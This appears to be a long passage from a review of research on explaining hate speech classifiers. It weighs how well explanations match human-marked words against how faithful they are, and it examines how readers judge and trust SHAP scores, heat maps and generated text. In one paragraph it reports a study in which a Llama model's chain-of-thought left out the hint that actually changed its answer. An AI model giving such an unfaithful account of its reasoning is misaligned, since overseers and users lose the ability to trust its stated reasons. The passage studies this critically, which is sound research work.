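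Another way to justify the comparison is to train the model on the marks, hoping it will learn to use people's reasons. Mathew and colleagues penalized models when their attention weights differed from the merged marks. These weights set how much each word position contributes to the model's summary of the post. The table shows results before and after adding the penalty for BERT and for a recurrent network, which is an older design.

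| Model and explanation | Token F1 (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
| Recurrent network, LIME | 0.386 → 0.407 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT, attention | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.468 → 0.452 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

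After training, the recurrent network's attention matched the words people marked much more closely, but its comprehensiveness barely changed and its sufficiency got slightly worse. LIME's explanations of BERT matched those words slightly less closely but became more faithful by both measures. Increasing the weight of the penalty raised alignment with the marked words and lowered comprehensiveness.

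A likely reason is that attention isn't a direct record of which words matter. DeYoung and colleagues note that by the time a model applies attention, it has already mixed information from different words. Attention on "pests" can therefore carry information about "Martians" as well.

Training on the words people marked may still improve the classifier. Mathew and colleagues measured how reliably models gave normal posts that mention a group lower toxicity scores than toxic posts that don't. With this training, BERT's result rose from 0.709 to 0.745, which is encouraging for the bakery post. The recurrent network's result fell from 0.662 to 0.636, although the paper states that the training improved every bias measure.

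Researchers can measure how sufficient the marked words are for a model's prediction instead of assuming that the model uses them. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, did this with four small language models on six datasets, including HateXplain. When only the marked words remained, BERT generally became less confident and the newer ModernBERT generally became more confident, so the same marks can evidently suit one model better than another. Training on the marks raised average classification scores in only 6 to 8 of 14 comparisons, depending on the model.

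### Alignment and faithfulness scores from 2026

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients on HateXplain. SHAP had an AUPRC of 0.43 for BERT and 0.48 for RoBERTa, while Integrated Gradients had 0.52 and 0.56. SHAP is therefore better than a random ranking, but not by a wide margin.

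Their "IOU-F1" is plain IoU, so it isn't comparable with the pass-mark version. The metric also selects every word that scores at or above the post's median. That is at least half of the words, while annotators marked about a quarter. On an average post, even a perfect ranking would score slightly under 0.5, so SHAP's 0.23 for BERT looks worse than it is.

Training RoBERTa on people's marks raised SHAP's AUPRC slightly, from 0.47 to 0.50. The paper lists the accuracy of RoBERTa trained only on labels as 0.69 in one table and 0.75 in another. Talukdar and colleagues didn't test faithfulness, and they warn readers not to confuse it with plausibility.

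In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured both faithfulness and agreement with the words people marked. They used HateXplain and BullySent, a set of posts that mix Hindi and English. They measured faithfulness as the fall in the model's confidence after deleting the top-ranked words. Gradient × input scores each word by multiplying its internal representation by the model's sensitivity to that representation.

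| Method | Token F1, HateXplain | Fall in confidence, HateXplain | Token F1, BullySent | Fall in confidence, BullySent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

On HateXplain, LIME scores worst on both measures, but a different method scores best on each. On BullySent, gradient × input matches the words people marked least closely but has the largest effect on the model's confidence. A designer who chose the method with the highest token F1 would pick attention for HateXplain and LIME for BullySent, but neither has the largest effect on confidence on its dataset. The paper's appendix contradicts this table, ranking attention first for alignment on both datasets.

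The comparison isn't entirely fair. Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate model for each method, pushing that method's scores towards the human marks, so each row describes a different model. They also let most methods select up to 25 words, more than the average post contains, but limited LIME to about ten. Deleting fewer words would naturally have a smaller effect.

The figures from Mathew and colleagues avoid this problem because they come from applying attention and LIME to the same models. LIME does better on both alignment and faithfulness for the recurrent network before rationale training and for BERT after it. For the recurrent network after rationale training, attention agrees better with people (0.506 against 0.407), but LIME is more faithful by both tests. Alignment was misleading in that case because the training directly targeted the attention weights.

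In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (July 2026), Firmawan and Darnoto found that SHAP beat attention on word deletion for every model they tried. They used film reviews and a hate speech dataset other than HateXplain, and did not compare the scores with human marks. Whether SHAP's alignment with human marks predicts its faithfulness on HateXplain is still an open question.

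### When annotators disagree

All these alignment scores depend on how researchers combine the workers' marks. One of the three imaginary workers marked "Martians". Under a majority vote, the explanation that cites only "pests" has a token F1 of 1, and SHAP's two-word explanation has 0.67. If researchers instead count any word that at least one worker marked, the scores swap, even though the classifier and both explanations are unchanged.

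*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) reports an average IoU of 0.35 between HateXplain annotators, while Mathew and colleagues report 0.54. On a single post, those figures would correspond to token F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.70. By the lower estimate, BERT's 0.497 is not far below the agreement between two people.

Muscato and colleagues trained BERT models on HateXplain marks merged in several ways and used attention as the explanation. These are the results for a method that trains attention and labels together:

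| Marks used in training | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Any annotator | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | −0.031 |
| Averaged, with a KL-divergence penalty | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
| Averaged, with a cross-entropy penalty | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.332 | 0.012 |

This table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that representations which preserve disagreement generally do better, because the two models trained on averaged marks came first and last on token F1. The choice of penalty seems to matter more than how the marks are merged. On a Portuguese dataset, where two experts marked each comment and agreed more often, the majority-vote model had the best token F1 (0.745, against 0.655 and 0.322 for averaged marks). Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of the differences may be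 noise.

Correlations between measures give conflicting evidence on whether alignment can stand in for faithfulness. Muscato and colleagues compared AUPRC with "soft" versions of the faithfulness tests, which dim each word according to its score instead of deleting it. Across ten HateXplain models, AUPRC had a correlation of −0.28 with soft comprehensiveness and 0.57 with soft sufficiency. Both signs mean that models with better alignment tended to have worse faithfulness. With only ten models, however, chance is a plausible explanation for correlations weaker than about 0.63.

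On the ordinary deletion tests, by contrast, better alignment with human marks went with better faithfulness. Across the same ten models, token F1 has a correlation of 0.43 with comprehensiveness and −0.86 with sufficiency (where lower is better), calculated from the published scores. This is probably the best evidence for using alignment as a stand-in for faithfulness, but it comes from models trained on human marks. Much of the −0.86 also reflects a difference between training methods, since the models that learned attention and labels together did well on both measures.

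Muscato and colleagues report a correlation of −0.52 between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so the two tended to improve together, but they wrongly describe the correlation as a trade-off.

They also asked five people of different ages, genders and nationalities to rate the explanations of 40 posts, which included correct and incorrect labels paired with correct and incorrect highlights. Each person saw the post, the model's label and the highlighted words, then rated plausibility, faithfulness and complexity from 1 to 5. Raters judged plausibility by whether they would have chosen similar words, and faithfulness by whether the words had probably influenced the model and whether removing them would change its prediction. The raters couldn't run the model, so their faithfulness scores measure perceived faithfulness.

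The human ratings were meant to be compared with the automatic measures, but the paper does not report a correlation between them. It reports that the raters often disagreed and gives two examples. In the example with high agreement, the highlighted words included "if", "do" and "who", and four of the five raters gave the explanation the top score for faithfulness. They may have been right, but the paper gives no deletion result for that post.

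## Whether readers can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one

Readers' ratings of faithfulness would be an easy substitute for deletion tests if they tracked actual faithfulness. Aziz compared such ratings with rationale alignment in a 2026 master's thesis at LUT University in Finland. The thesis is also the most direct test so far of the effect of combining a written explanation of a hate speech label with SHAP scores.

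### Eight readers and 9,600 ratings

Eight people each rated 100 cases from three hate speech datasets. Every case came in four versions: BERT's label alone, an explanation by GPT alone, a GPT explanation based on BERT's label, and a GPT explanation with SHAP scores. The readers rated each version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, for a total of 9,600 ratings.

Readers rated all three GPT versions above the bare label on all three scales, by 0.48 to 0.67 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 of a point, equivalent to a reader giving one extra point in 17 of every 100 cases.

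The faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to how well the explanations matched the words that HateXplain's annotators had marked, with all correlations below 0.03. SHAP scores didn't help readers recognize the explanations that matched. Trust also barely fell when the classification was wrong, staying at 96 to 98% of its level for correct classifications.

Aziz concludes that fluent language strongly influences credibility. That is plausible, but the comparison with a bare label doesn't establish it. A bare label gives no reasons, so almost any relevant sentence, however clumsy, would probably seem more credible. A test of fluency alone would need a version that gave the same reasons in bad prose.

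The trust result also has a less worrying interpretation. A "wrong" classification is one that differs from the dataset's label, and people disagree about hate speech often enough that some readers may have agreed with BERT's classification. Readers were also rating the explanations, and a good explanation of a mistake can deserve a high rating for faithfulness, though it's harder to see why it should deserve the same trust.

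The study collected many ratings, but they came from only eight people, so they are weak evidence about readers in general. Suppose seven of the eight rated faithfulness higher with SHAP scores and one rated it lower. Eight coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided 7% of the time. Each reader also saw all four versions, and comparing versions can exaggerate the differences between them.

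The rise of 0.17 is also hard to interpret because the thesis's abstract doesn't make clear whether GPT or the readers were given the SHAP scores. It describes the last version as a GPT explanation "enhanced with SHAP-based token importance scores", which could mean that GPT received the scores, that readers saw them, or both. If GPT received them, readers may have been right to rate its text higher, but if only the readers saw them, the text was no more faithful than before. The abstract also doesn't name the version that scored 0.17 lower.

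The change seems to have been specific to faithfulness. Aziz had expected readers to rate GPT's explanations higher for plausibility than for faithfulness. They didn't do so consistently, and only the version with SHAP scores was rated higher for faithfulness than for plausibility. Readers apparently took the SHAP scores as evidence about the model, not just as a sign of a better explanation.

### Why a correlation near zero is odd

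This result does not necessarily mean that the readers fell for plausible text, because rationale alignment is itself a measure of plausibility. A reader who knew nothing about BERT and rated every explanation by how sensible it sounded should still have given higher ratings to explanations that cited the marked words. The correlation would then be clearly positive, even though the reader could not detect faithfulness.

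One possible reason it wasn't is that GPT's explanations were too similar. If nearly all of them cite sensible words, there is little difference between them for the ratings to reflect. Another is that overlap is a crude measure for free text. "The post demands the removal of a whole group of people" is a good paraphrase of "send" and "back", but it uses neither word, so neither would count toward its overlap.

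Noise probably also contributed. HateXplain's annotators often marked different words, and readers use rating scales differently. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, but real differences between explanations account for only half of the variation in the alignment scores and 30% of the variation in the ratings. The observed correlation would then be 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.15, which is much weaker than the true correlation but still above 0.03.

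The number of posts matters more. Only HateXplain supplied marked words, so the other two datasets couldn't contribute to this result. If a third of the 100 cases came from HateXplain, each version had 33 explanations with an alignment score. A correlation of zero across 33 explanations is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.34 to 0.34, and having eight people rate each explanation doesn't increase the number of explanations.

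Some independent evidence suggests that readers pay little attention to which words an explanation cites. *Trust and Usefulness of Extractive Rationales* (2025), a thesis with 211 participants, compared two sets of words chosen to explain the classification of disaster tweets, one picked by people and the other by a language model. It found no significant differences in trust or usefulness, but the model may have picked words similar to those people picked.

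Using alignment as "ground truth" could also have hidden a real ability to recognize faithful explanations, since alignment alone doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful, as *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also finds. A reader who rightly gave a high rating to an explanation that truthfully cited "immigrants" would be counted as mistaken if the annotators hadn't marked that word. And the explanation that GPT wrote alone wasn't based on BERT's label, so it's unclear which model it was supposed to be faithful to.

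The thesis shows that eight readers' faithfulness ratings didn't track how closely the explanations matched the words other people had marked. Finding out whether the ratings tracked faithfulness to BERT would take experiments that control faithfulness directly.

### When readers are told how faithful an explanation is

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors explanations that each highlighted part of an image, along with an "F-score" for how faithful the explanation was. The score is the share of slightly altered inputs on which a simple model built from the explanation gives roughly the same output as the real model. Participants learned how to read the score before they began.

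Students and doctors judged image classifiers for three tasks: telling male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from viceroys, and pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers created experts by teaching participants what to look for. Only the students got a lesson on butterfly sexes, both groups got one on butterfly species, and neither got one on X-rays, which the doctors already knew.

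For each task, participants saw four invented explanations. Each highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and showed an F-score that was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Participants then recommended or rejected the model on a scale from −2 to 2. They were told that every model was 97% accurate and that each image involved a different model.

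| Readers and task | Effect of a sensible highlight (F-score high / low) | Effect of a high F-score (highlight sensible / odd) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without a lesson, butterfly sexes | −0.10 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.80 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.09 |
| Students with a lesson, butterfly sexes | 1.50 / 1.05 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 / 1.11 | 0.82 / 0.11 |

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and experts base theirs on agreement with what they know. The claim about experts is well supported. Every effect of a sensible highlight on experts was significant, including on the species task, where both groups were experts and the F-score had little effect (−0.11 to 0.30). One doctor wrote that the heat maps were more important than "any F value stats".

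The first half is much weaker. Of the F-score's four effects on lay participants, only the 0.80 was significant after correction for multiple tests. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 tests is 0.0014, which is the threshold its marked results actually meet.) On X-rays with a sensible highlight, the F-score moved the doctors more than the students, by 0.82 against 0.32, although neither effect was significant. Even if the students had nothing else to go on, they didn't rely much on the F-score.

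The F-score was printed beside the image in this experiment, so nobody had to work out which explanations were faithful. The experts still preferred an explanation that looked right but had a very poor score to one that looked wrong but had an excellent score. A moderator has strong views about what makes a post hateful, so a good deletion-test result printed beside the explanation that cites "immigrants" might not make the moderator much more likely to prefer it.

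### How readers misjudge highlighted words

Readers can compare a written explanation with the scores only if they read the scores correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether readers do this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). Fifty crowdworkers saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, with each word coloured according to its score. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

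The scores were deliberately random, because a faithful display can contain scores that make no sense to people, and because random scores cover the range of colours evenly. A statistical model separated the effect of the colour from the effects of the word and the sentence, and allowed for each person's rating habits.

Colour had by far the largest effect on how important people rated each word, so they mostly read the display as intended. But several things that should have been irrelevant also changed their ratings. People rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. They rated words in long sentences as less important. Ratings also rose as the session went on, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones with the same colour.

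Schuff and colleagues attribute this last effect to readers judging what would matter to them instead of what influenced the model. Participants' comments support this. One gave a strongly coloured full stop a rating of only 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would be important. If the model did react to the full stop, that reader discounted the most useful information on the screen. Weaker language models made the same mistake when they turned surprising SHAP values into sensible reasons.

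Two further experiments tested how general these effects were. One used German sentences, a fact-checking task and 25 people. The other had 60 people and used real scores from Integrated Gradients. Only the effect of word length appeared in all three experiments. The effect of sentence length and the drift over the session appeared in both experiments with random scores but not in the one with real scores, and the effect of positive and negative words appeared only in the first experiment.

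The experiment with real scores also tested two remedies. One was a bar chart, which gives every word the same amount of space, and it eliminated the effect of word length. The other adjusted the colours in advance, darkening words that readers would probably underrate and lightening those they would probably overrate. This removed the drift over the session, but the drift hadn't been significant with ordinary colours in that experiment. The adjustment also introduced a new distortion by word length. With both remedies, people still judged a word by its rank within the sentence instead of by its own score.

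A bar chart is therefore a reasonable default for the moderator's screen, but it only corrects errors in visual perception. Readers also draw conclusions that no display of scores supports. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants usually interpreted the ranking and direction of features correctly when the explanation showed them. When the explanation didn't contain what they wanted to know, they rarely concluded that it was missing, and filled the gap with their own assumptions instead. A score of +0.41 on "immigrants" doesn't show what would happen if the post said "tourists", but a moderator may well think it does.

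### Predicting the model from inaccurate heat maps

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled faithfulness more precisely than any of these studies. They invented a classifier that sorted wavy curves into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a dip. Each curve had other peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed a heat map to find the stretch that determined the class. Because they had made up the rule, the researchers knew exactly how accurate each heat map was.

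Each of the 200 participants saw heat maps of only one quality level. The maps covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch of the curve, and the rest of the colour fell beside it. Participants predicted the classifier's decision for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
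|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Less accurate heat maps reduced people's ability to predict the classifier more than their sense of understanding it. With fully accurate heat maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. That share fell by a little over a third between the best and worst heat maps, while participants' advantage over guessing fell by almost 90%, from 19 points to 2.5.

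Among people with fully accurate heat maps, those who rated the explanations higher tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. In the other three groups, most correlations were close to zero. A reader's feeling of understanding was therefore some evidence of actual understanding only if the explanation was accurate, and a reader trying to judge its accuracy would not yet know that.

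These participants made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether they were right, which is feedback a moderator usually lacks. People with poor heat maps therefore had a chance to notice that their predictions weren't improving. But each person saw only one quality of heat map and couldn't compare it with a better one. The survey covered understanding and satisfaction, not whether the heat map was faithful. The curves also had no meaning that could make one explanation more plausible than another. With real posts, a plausible explanation could make unfaithfulness even harder to notice.

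Accurate heat maps didn't guarantee understanding either. With full overlap, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, and 11 of those 23 couldn't state the right rule. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heat map, not the curve beneath it, when asked what pattern the AI used.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

Heat maps at least point to specific parts of the input. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can work out from prose what mattered. They used step-by-step reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had written for 15 school maths problems. For each sentence, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model continue from there. If the continuation had a different meaning, the removed sentence had influenced it.

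Eighty people answered 50 questions of this kind. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had mattered, and showed what the model wrote when that sentence was missing. Readers chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader scored 48%. Readers who took longer, had a scientific background, or had more experience with AI did no better. On 25 questions, at least half of the readers chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 10 of them.

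This striking result came from an unusual task. In one problem, a man called James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most people would probably choose the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The model could still get the distance from the problem itself if the 60-metre sentence was missing, but it moved on to a different point without the "Hmm" sentence.

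The test therefore measured what determined the model's next sentence, which isn't necessarily what determined its answer. James's total would probably have been the same either way. A reader who picked the 60-metre sentence was wrong about how the model produced the text, but not obviously wrong about the arithmetic.

Readers were right 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3. The second figure is below chance, so readers' instincts about what mattered to Qwen3 may have misled them. But each figure rests on only about 25 questions from easy problems, and readers might do better or worse with other models. A safer conclusion is that reading a model's prose carefully is a poor way to find out which parts of it the model used.

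### What could give an unfaithful explanation away

An explanation can be unfaithful even if everything it says about the post is true. In a hint test from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a small Llama model's reasoning left out the hint that had changed its answer, yet looked just like faithful reasoning. A reader who saw only that text, however careful, could not have told the difference, because the evidence was in the answer the model gave without the hint.

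Omissions are hard to spot even when readers are looking for flaws. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in AI reasoning about 400 moral scenarios. Omissions were the most common error in the real output of six models, and neither people nor models caught them reliably. The two sentences on the moderator's screen omit that the classifier tends to react to the word "immigrants".

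Attentive readers can spot some unfaithful explanations without running any tests. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) told people that an AI predicted Eurovision results from a song's lyrics, artist and country. There was no such AI. The researchers made the predictions right half the time and had ChatGPT write each explanation around a randomly chosen line from the song. One explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery". A reader could have noticed that a system without the recording couldn't have known about this.

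The 40 people who saw these explanations were more critical of the AI's performance than the 40 who saw only predictions, and fewer of them followed its suggestions. Yet they reported more trust in it. Only 31 of the 80 completed the trust questionnaire, so this contrast could easily be due to chance. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), text written for a different prediction raised readers' confidence about as much as the correct text did.

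Readers are better at judging whether a justification is good, though not consistently. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues had GPT-3, now a very old model, argue both that a tweet was hateful and that it wasn't, for each of 100 HateXplain tweets. They recruited 2,400 people to rate the arguments. For hateful tweets, readers found the correct argument much more persuasive than the wrong one (3.60 against 2.33 out of 5), but for tweets that weren't hateful, they found the wrong one slightly more persuasive (3.37 against 3.03).

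The explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets, compared with the judgments of people who saw no explanation. The original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so some of these errors are debatable. Showing both arguments side by side reduced the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that giving the case for and against an AI's answer reduced misplaced trust. Seeing both sides helps readers decide whether the label is right, but it doesn't help them find out why the classifier chose it.

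Language models can't reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones either. *XAI-Arena* (2026) had language models rate the faithfulness of SHAP and LIME explanations and compared the ratings with scores from a deletion test, in which a lower score means a more faithful explanation. The correlation was −0.127, which is in the right direction but very weak. The models agreed much more closely with people, with a correlation of 0.69 across 32 average ratings of text explanations on various qualities. A platform that used a language model to screen its explanations would mostly select ones that people already like.

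## Why an attribution display can raise trust whatever it shows

Readers in Aziz's thesis rated explanations 0.17 points higher for faithfulness when they came with SHAP scores, though their ratings didn't track how well the explanations matched the human rationales. The scores may have acted as a trust cue. A moderator with four hundred posts in the queue has no time to compare every red word with the written explanation, and may not know how, but can see decimals, colours and fluent prose at a glance. Because people usually have to work carefully to produce such things, readers can reasonably take them as signs of rigour, but this shortcut fails when software adds them to good and bad explanations alike.

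The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out a general theory of such shortcuts, the elaboration likelihood model, in 1986. It holds that people weigh the content of a message when they have the motivation and ability, and otherwise go by surface features. In the best-known experiment, from 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. People agreed more often when the request came with a reason, even an empty one such as needing to make copies. As Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) point out in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, only an informative reason made people more willing when agreeing had larger consequences. Trust cues should therefore matter most in routine decisions, such as reviewing the three-hundredth post of a shift.

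### The content-swap test

A rise in trust doesn't prove that a display works as a cue, because a good explanation ought to raise trust as well. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the look of the display and replacing its content with something irrelevant or wrong. Suppose moderators rate their trust at 3.2 out of 5 with no display, 3.7 with the real scores, and 3.6 with the same scores shuffled among the words. The rise then has two parts:

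$$\underbrace{3.7-3.2}_{\text{total rise}} \;=\; \underbrace{3.6-3.2}_{\text{presence}} \;+\; \underbrace{3.7-3.6}_{\text{content}}$$

Having a display at all accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 points, and having the right scores accounts for 0.1.

The result depends on which highlights the researcher swaps in. Shuffling might put the deepest red on "before" and "too". Trust could then fall because those words look silly, even if the moderators know nothing about the classifier. A stricter test would highlight "wreck" and "back", which look sensible but barely affected the output. If trust falls for the silly words and holds for the sensible ones, the moderators are responding to how plausible the highlights look.

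The test also needs enough people to show that two ratings are close. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave 30 people a nutrition recommender with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty and real explanations produced similar trust, but with about ten people per group, their true effects could still differ substantially.

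*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) has the same difficulty. People guessed ages from photographs with the help of a model's prediction and a heat map, and the study measured trust by how close their guesses came to the prediction. Random heat maps didn't significantly lower this trust compared with no heat map, but the uncertainty interval doesn't rule out that they moved guesses as much as 1.48 years further from the prediction. People also rated the random maps slightly worse than the good ones (4.71 against 5.37 out of 7), so some may have noticed a difference.

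### Text about SHAP values in energy forecasting

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Fabian Lukassen and colleagues (2026) ran a swap test with language models in place of human readers. The study used a model that forecasts one French household's electricity consumption a week ahead. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned the forecast and its SHAP values into a text of up to six bullet points. Both language models then acted as judges in five experiments. They made 2,730 judgments and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

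In every row of this table, the judges had the SHAP values whether or not they also had the text, so comparing the columns shows what the text added.

| Task | Accuracy without → with text | Confidence without → with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% → 39.2% | 3.81 → 3.92 |
| The same task, repeated for the swap test | 45.0% → 47.9% | 3.81 → 3.95 |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% → 57.9% | 3.97 → 4.00 |
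| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% → 40.5% | 3.57 → 3.57 |
| Call a forecast reliable or unreliable, normal inputs | 95.0% → 98.3% | 3.98 → 3.99 |
| Call a forecast reliable or unreliable, corrupted inputs | 30.0% → 15.0% | 3.82 → 3.89 |

None of the gains in accuracy was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence against the text than it seems. The judges estimated the error by choosing one of four bands, and 29 of the 60 weeks fell in the same band. Always picking that band would have been right 48% of the time, higher than every result in the first two experiments. The judges probably lacked the information to do well with or without the text. In the fourth experiment, the text could have multiplied the odds of a right answer by anything from 0.75 to 4.61.

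The first experiment also measured the effect of the SHAP values themselves. The judges' average confidence was 3.33 when they saw only the forecast and its inputs. It rose to 3.41 with SHAP values added, to 3.50 with the model's general accuracy statistics added instead, and to 3.81 with both. The SHAP values alone therefore raised confidence only slightly, and the text raised it less than the two sets of numbers did together.

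Lukassen and colleagues report that confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 with the forecast alone to 3.90 with the numbers and the text. Going by their figures, confidence in right answers rose even more, from about 3.10 to 3.95.

In the swap test, the judges received a text that a language model had written for a different week. They also had the correct SHAP values, so a careful judge could have noticed that the text didn't match. Average confidence was 3.81 with no text, 3.90 with the wrong text and 3.95 with the right one. According to the paper's abstract, the presence of text, not its content, drives the rise.

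The data are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. The rise for the wrong text had a p-value of .051, just above the usual .05 threshold. The difference between the two texts could be due to chance (p = .12), but that doesn't show the texts were equivalent. At face value, the wrong text produced a rise of 0.09 points and the right text a rise of 0.14, so the content would account for about a third of the larger rise. The rise from the right text is also uncertain, because the first experiment compared the same two conditions and found no reliable difference (p = .62).

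The last experiment tested whether the judges could recognize a forecast based on bad data. The researchers altered the record of past consumption to look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, then recomputed the forecasts, scores and texts. The judges called these forecasts unreliable 30% of the time without the text and 15% with it, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance.

The content of the texts could explain this drop without a trust cue. The texts described the SHAP values accurately, but those values came from corrupted inputs, and Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the language models made strange numbers sound reasonable. The experiment could have tested this with texts from other weeks, but it didn't include them. The texts also made the judges less likely to reject normal forecasts, from 5.0% to 1.7%, so they may simply have made the judges more willing to call any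 forecast reliable.

These results can't show that people use text as a shortcut when they are busy, because the judges were language models, which are never short of time in that sense. The two judges were also evaluating their own and each other's texts, and both are well behind current models. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be more susceptible to fluent text, but they didn't test any people.

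### Trust and the feeling of understanding

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven displays, including a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death and a job prediction with coloured words. Everyone saw each display alone and with a text GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about it. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction.

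The text raised average perceived understanding by 0.35 points, from 3.61, and average trust by 0.26, from 3.76. An earlier run with 63 people and text written by GPT-4o found slightly larger rises. The rises were smallest for the coloured words, the display closest to the moderator's screen, at 0.19 for understanding and 0.14 for trust, and the rise in trust could be due to chance. People already felt they understood this display better than the others, so the text had less room to raise their ratings.

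Truss and colleagues conclude that trust follows understanding. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one effect runs through another. The text raised understanding by 0.351, and each extra point of understanding went with 0.682 of a point more trust. The effect on trust then divides as follows:

$$\underbrace{0.255}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{0.351 \times 0.682}_{\text{through understanding, } 0.239} \;+\; \underbrace{0.016}_{\text{remainder}}$$

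The remainder is indistinguishable from zero. If people trusted the predictions more because they had learned something about the model, the text did more than prompt them to trust it.

But the study measured only how much people felt they understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text can create an illusion of understanding, which would produce the same figures. They didn't test comprehension, ask people to find errors or measure reliance. They also had no condition with swapped text, so the study can't separate the effect of the text's presence from the effect of its content. Someone who thought the page looked more professional might have rated both their understanding and their trust a point higher, and in the mediation analysis this would have appeared as trust that came from understanding.

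The text had six sections, but participants spent only about 5% longer on pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have skimmed it and taken its length as a good sign. A more charitable explanation is that the text saved them time they would have spent trying to understand the chart.

Some of the text also gave people reasons to trust the system that did not depend on understanding the display. GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to include improvements in accuracy from the original studies where available. The text for a heat map of a faulty circuit board included the finding that such maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A reader could find that statistic reassuring even if they ignored the heat map. This display had some of the largest gains in both understanding and trust.

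*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people still feel they understand a model once their understanding is tested. Participants played private lenders and explored a table of 16 loan requests, in which red and blue shading showed how each detail affected the predicted risk of default. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 online.

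| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without SHAP values | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. A rating of 4 was supposed to mean that someone understood the relative importance of the features, so most people had overrated their understanding.

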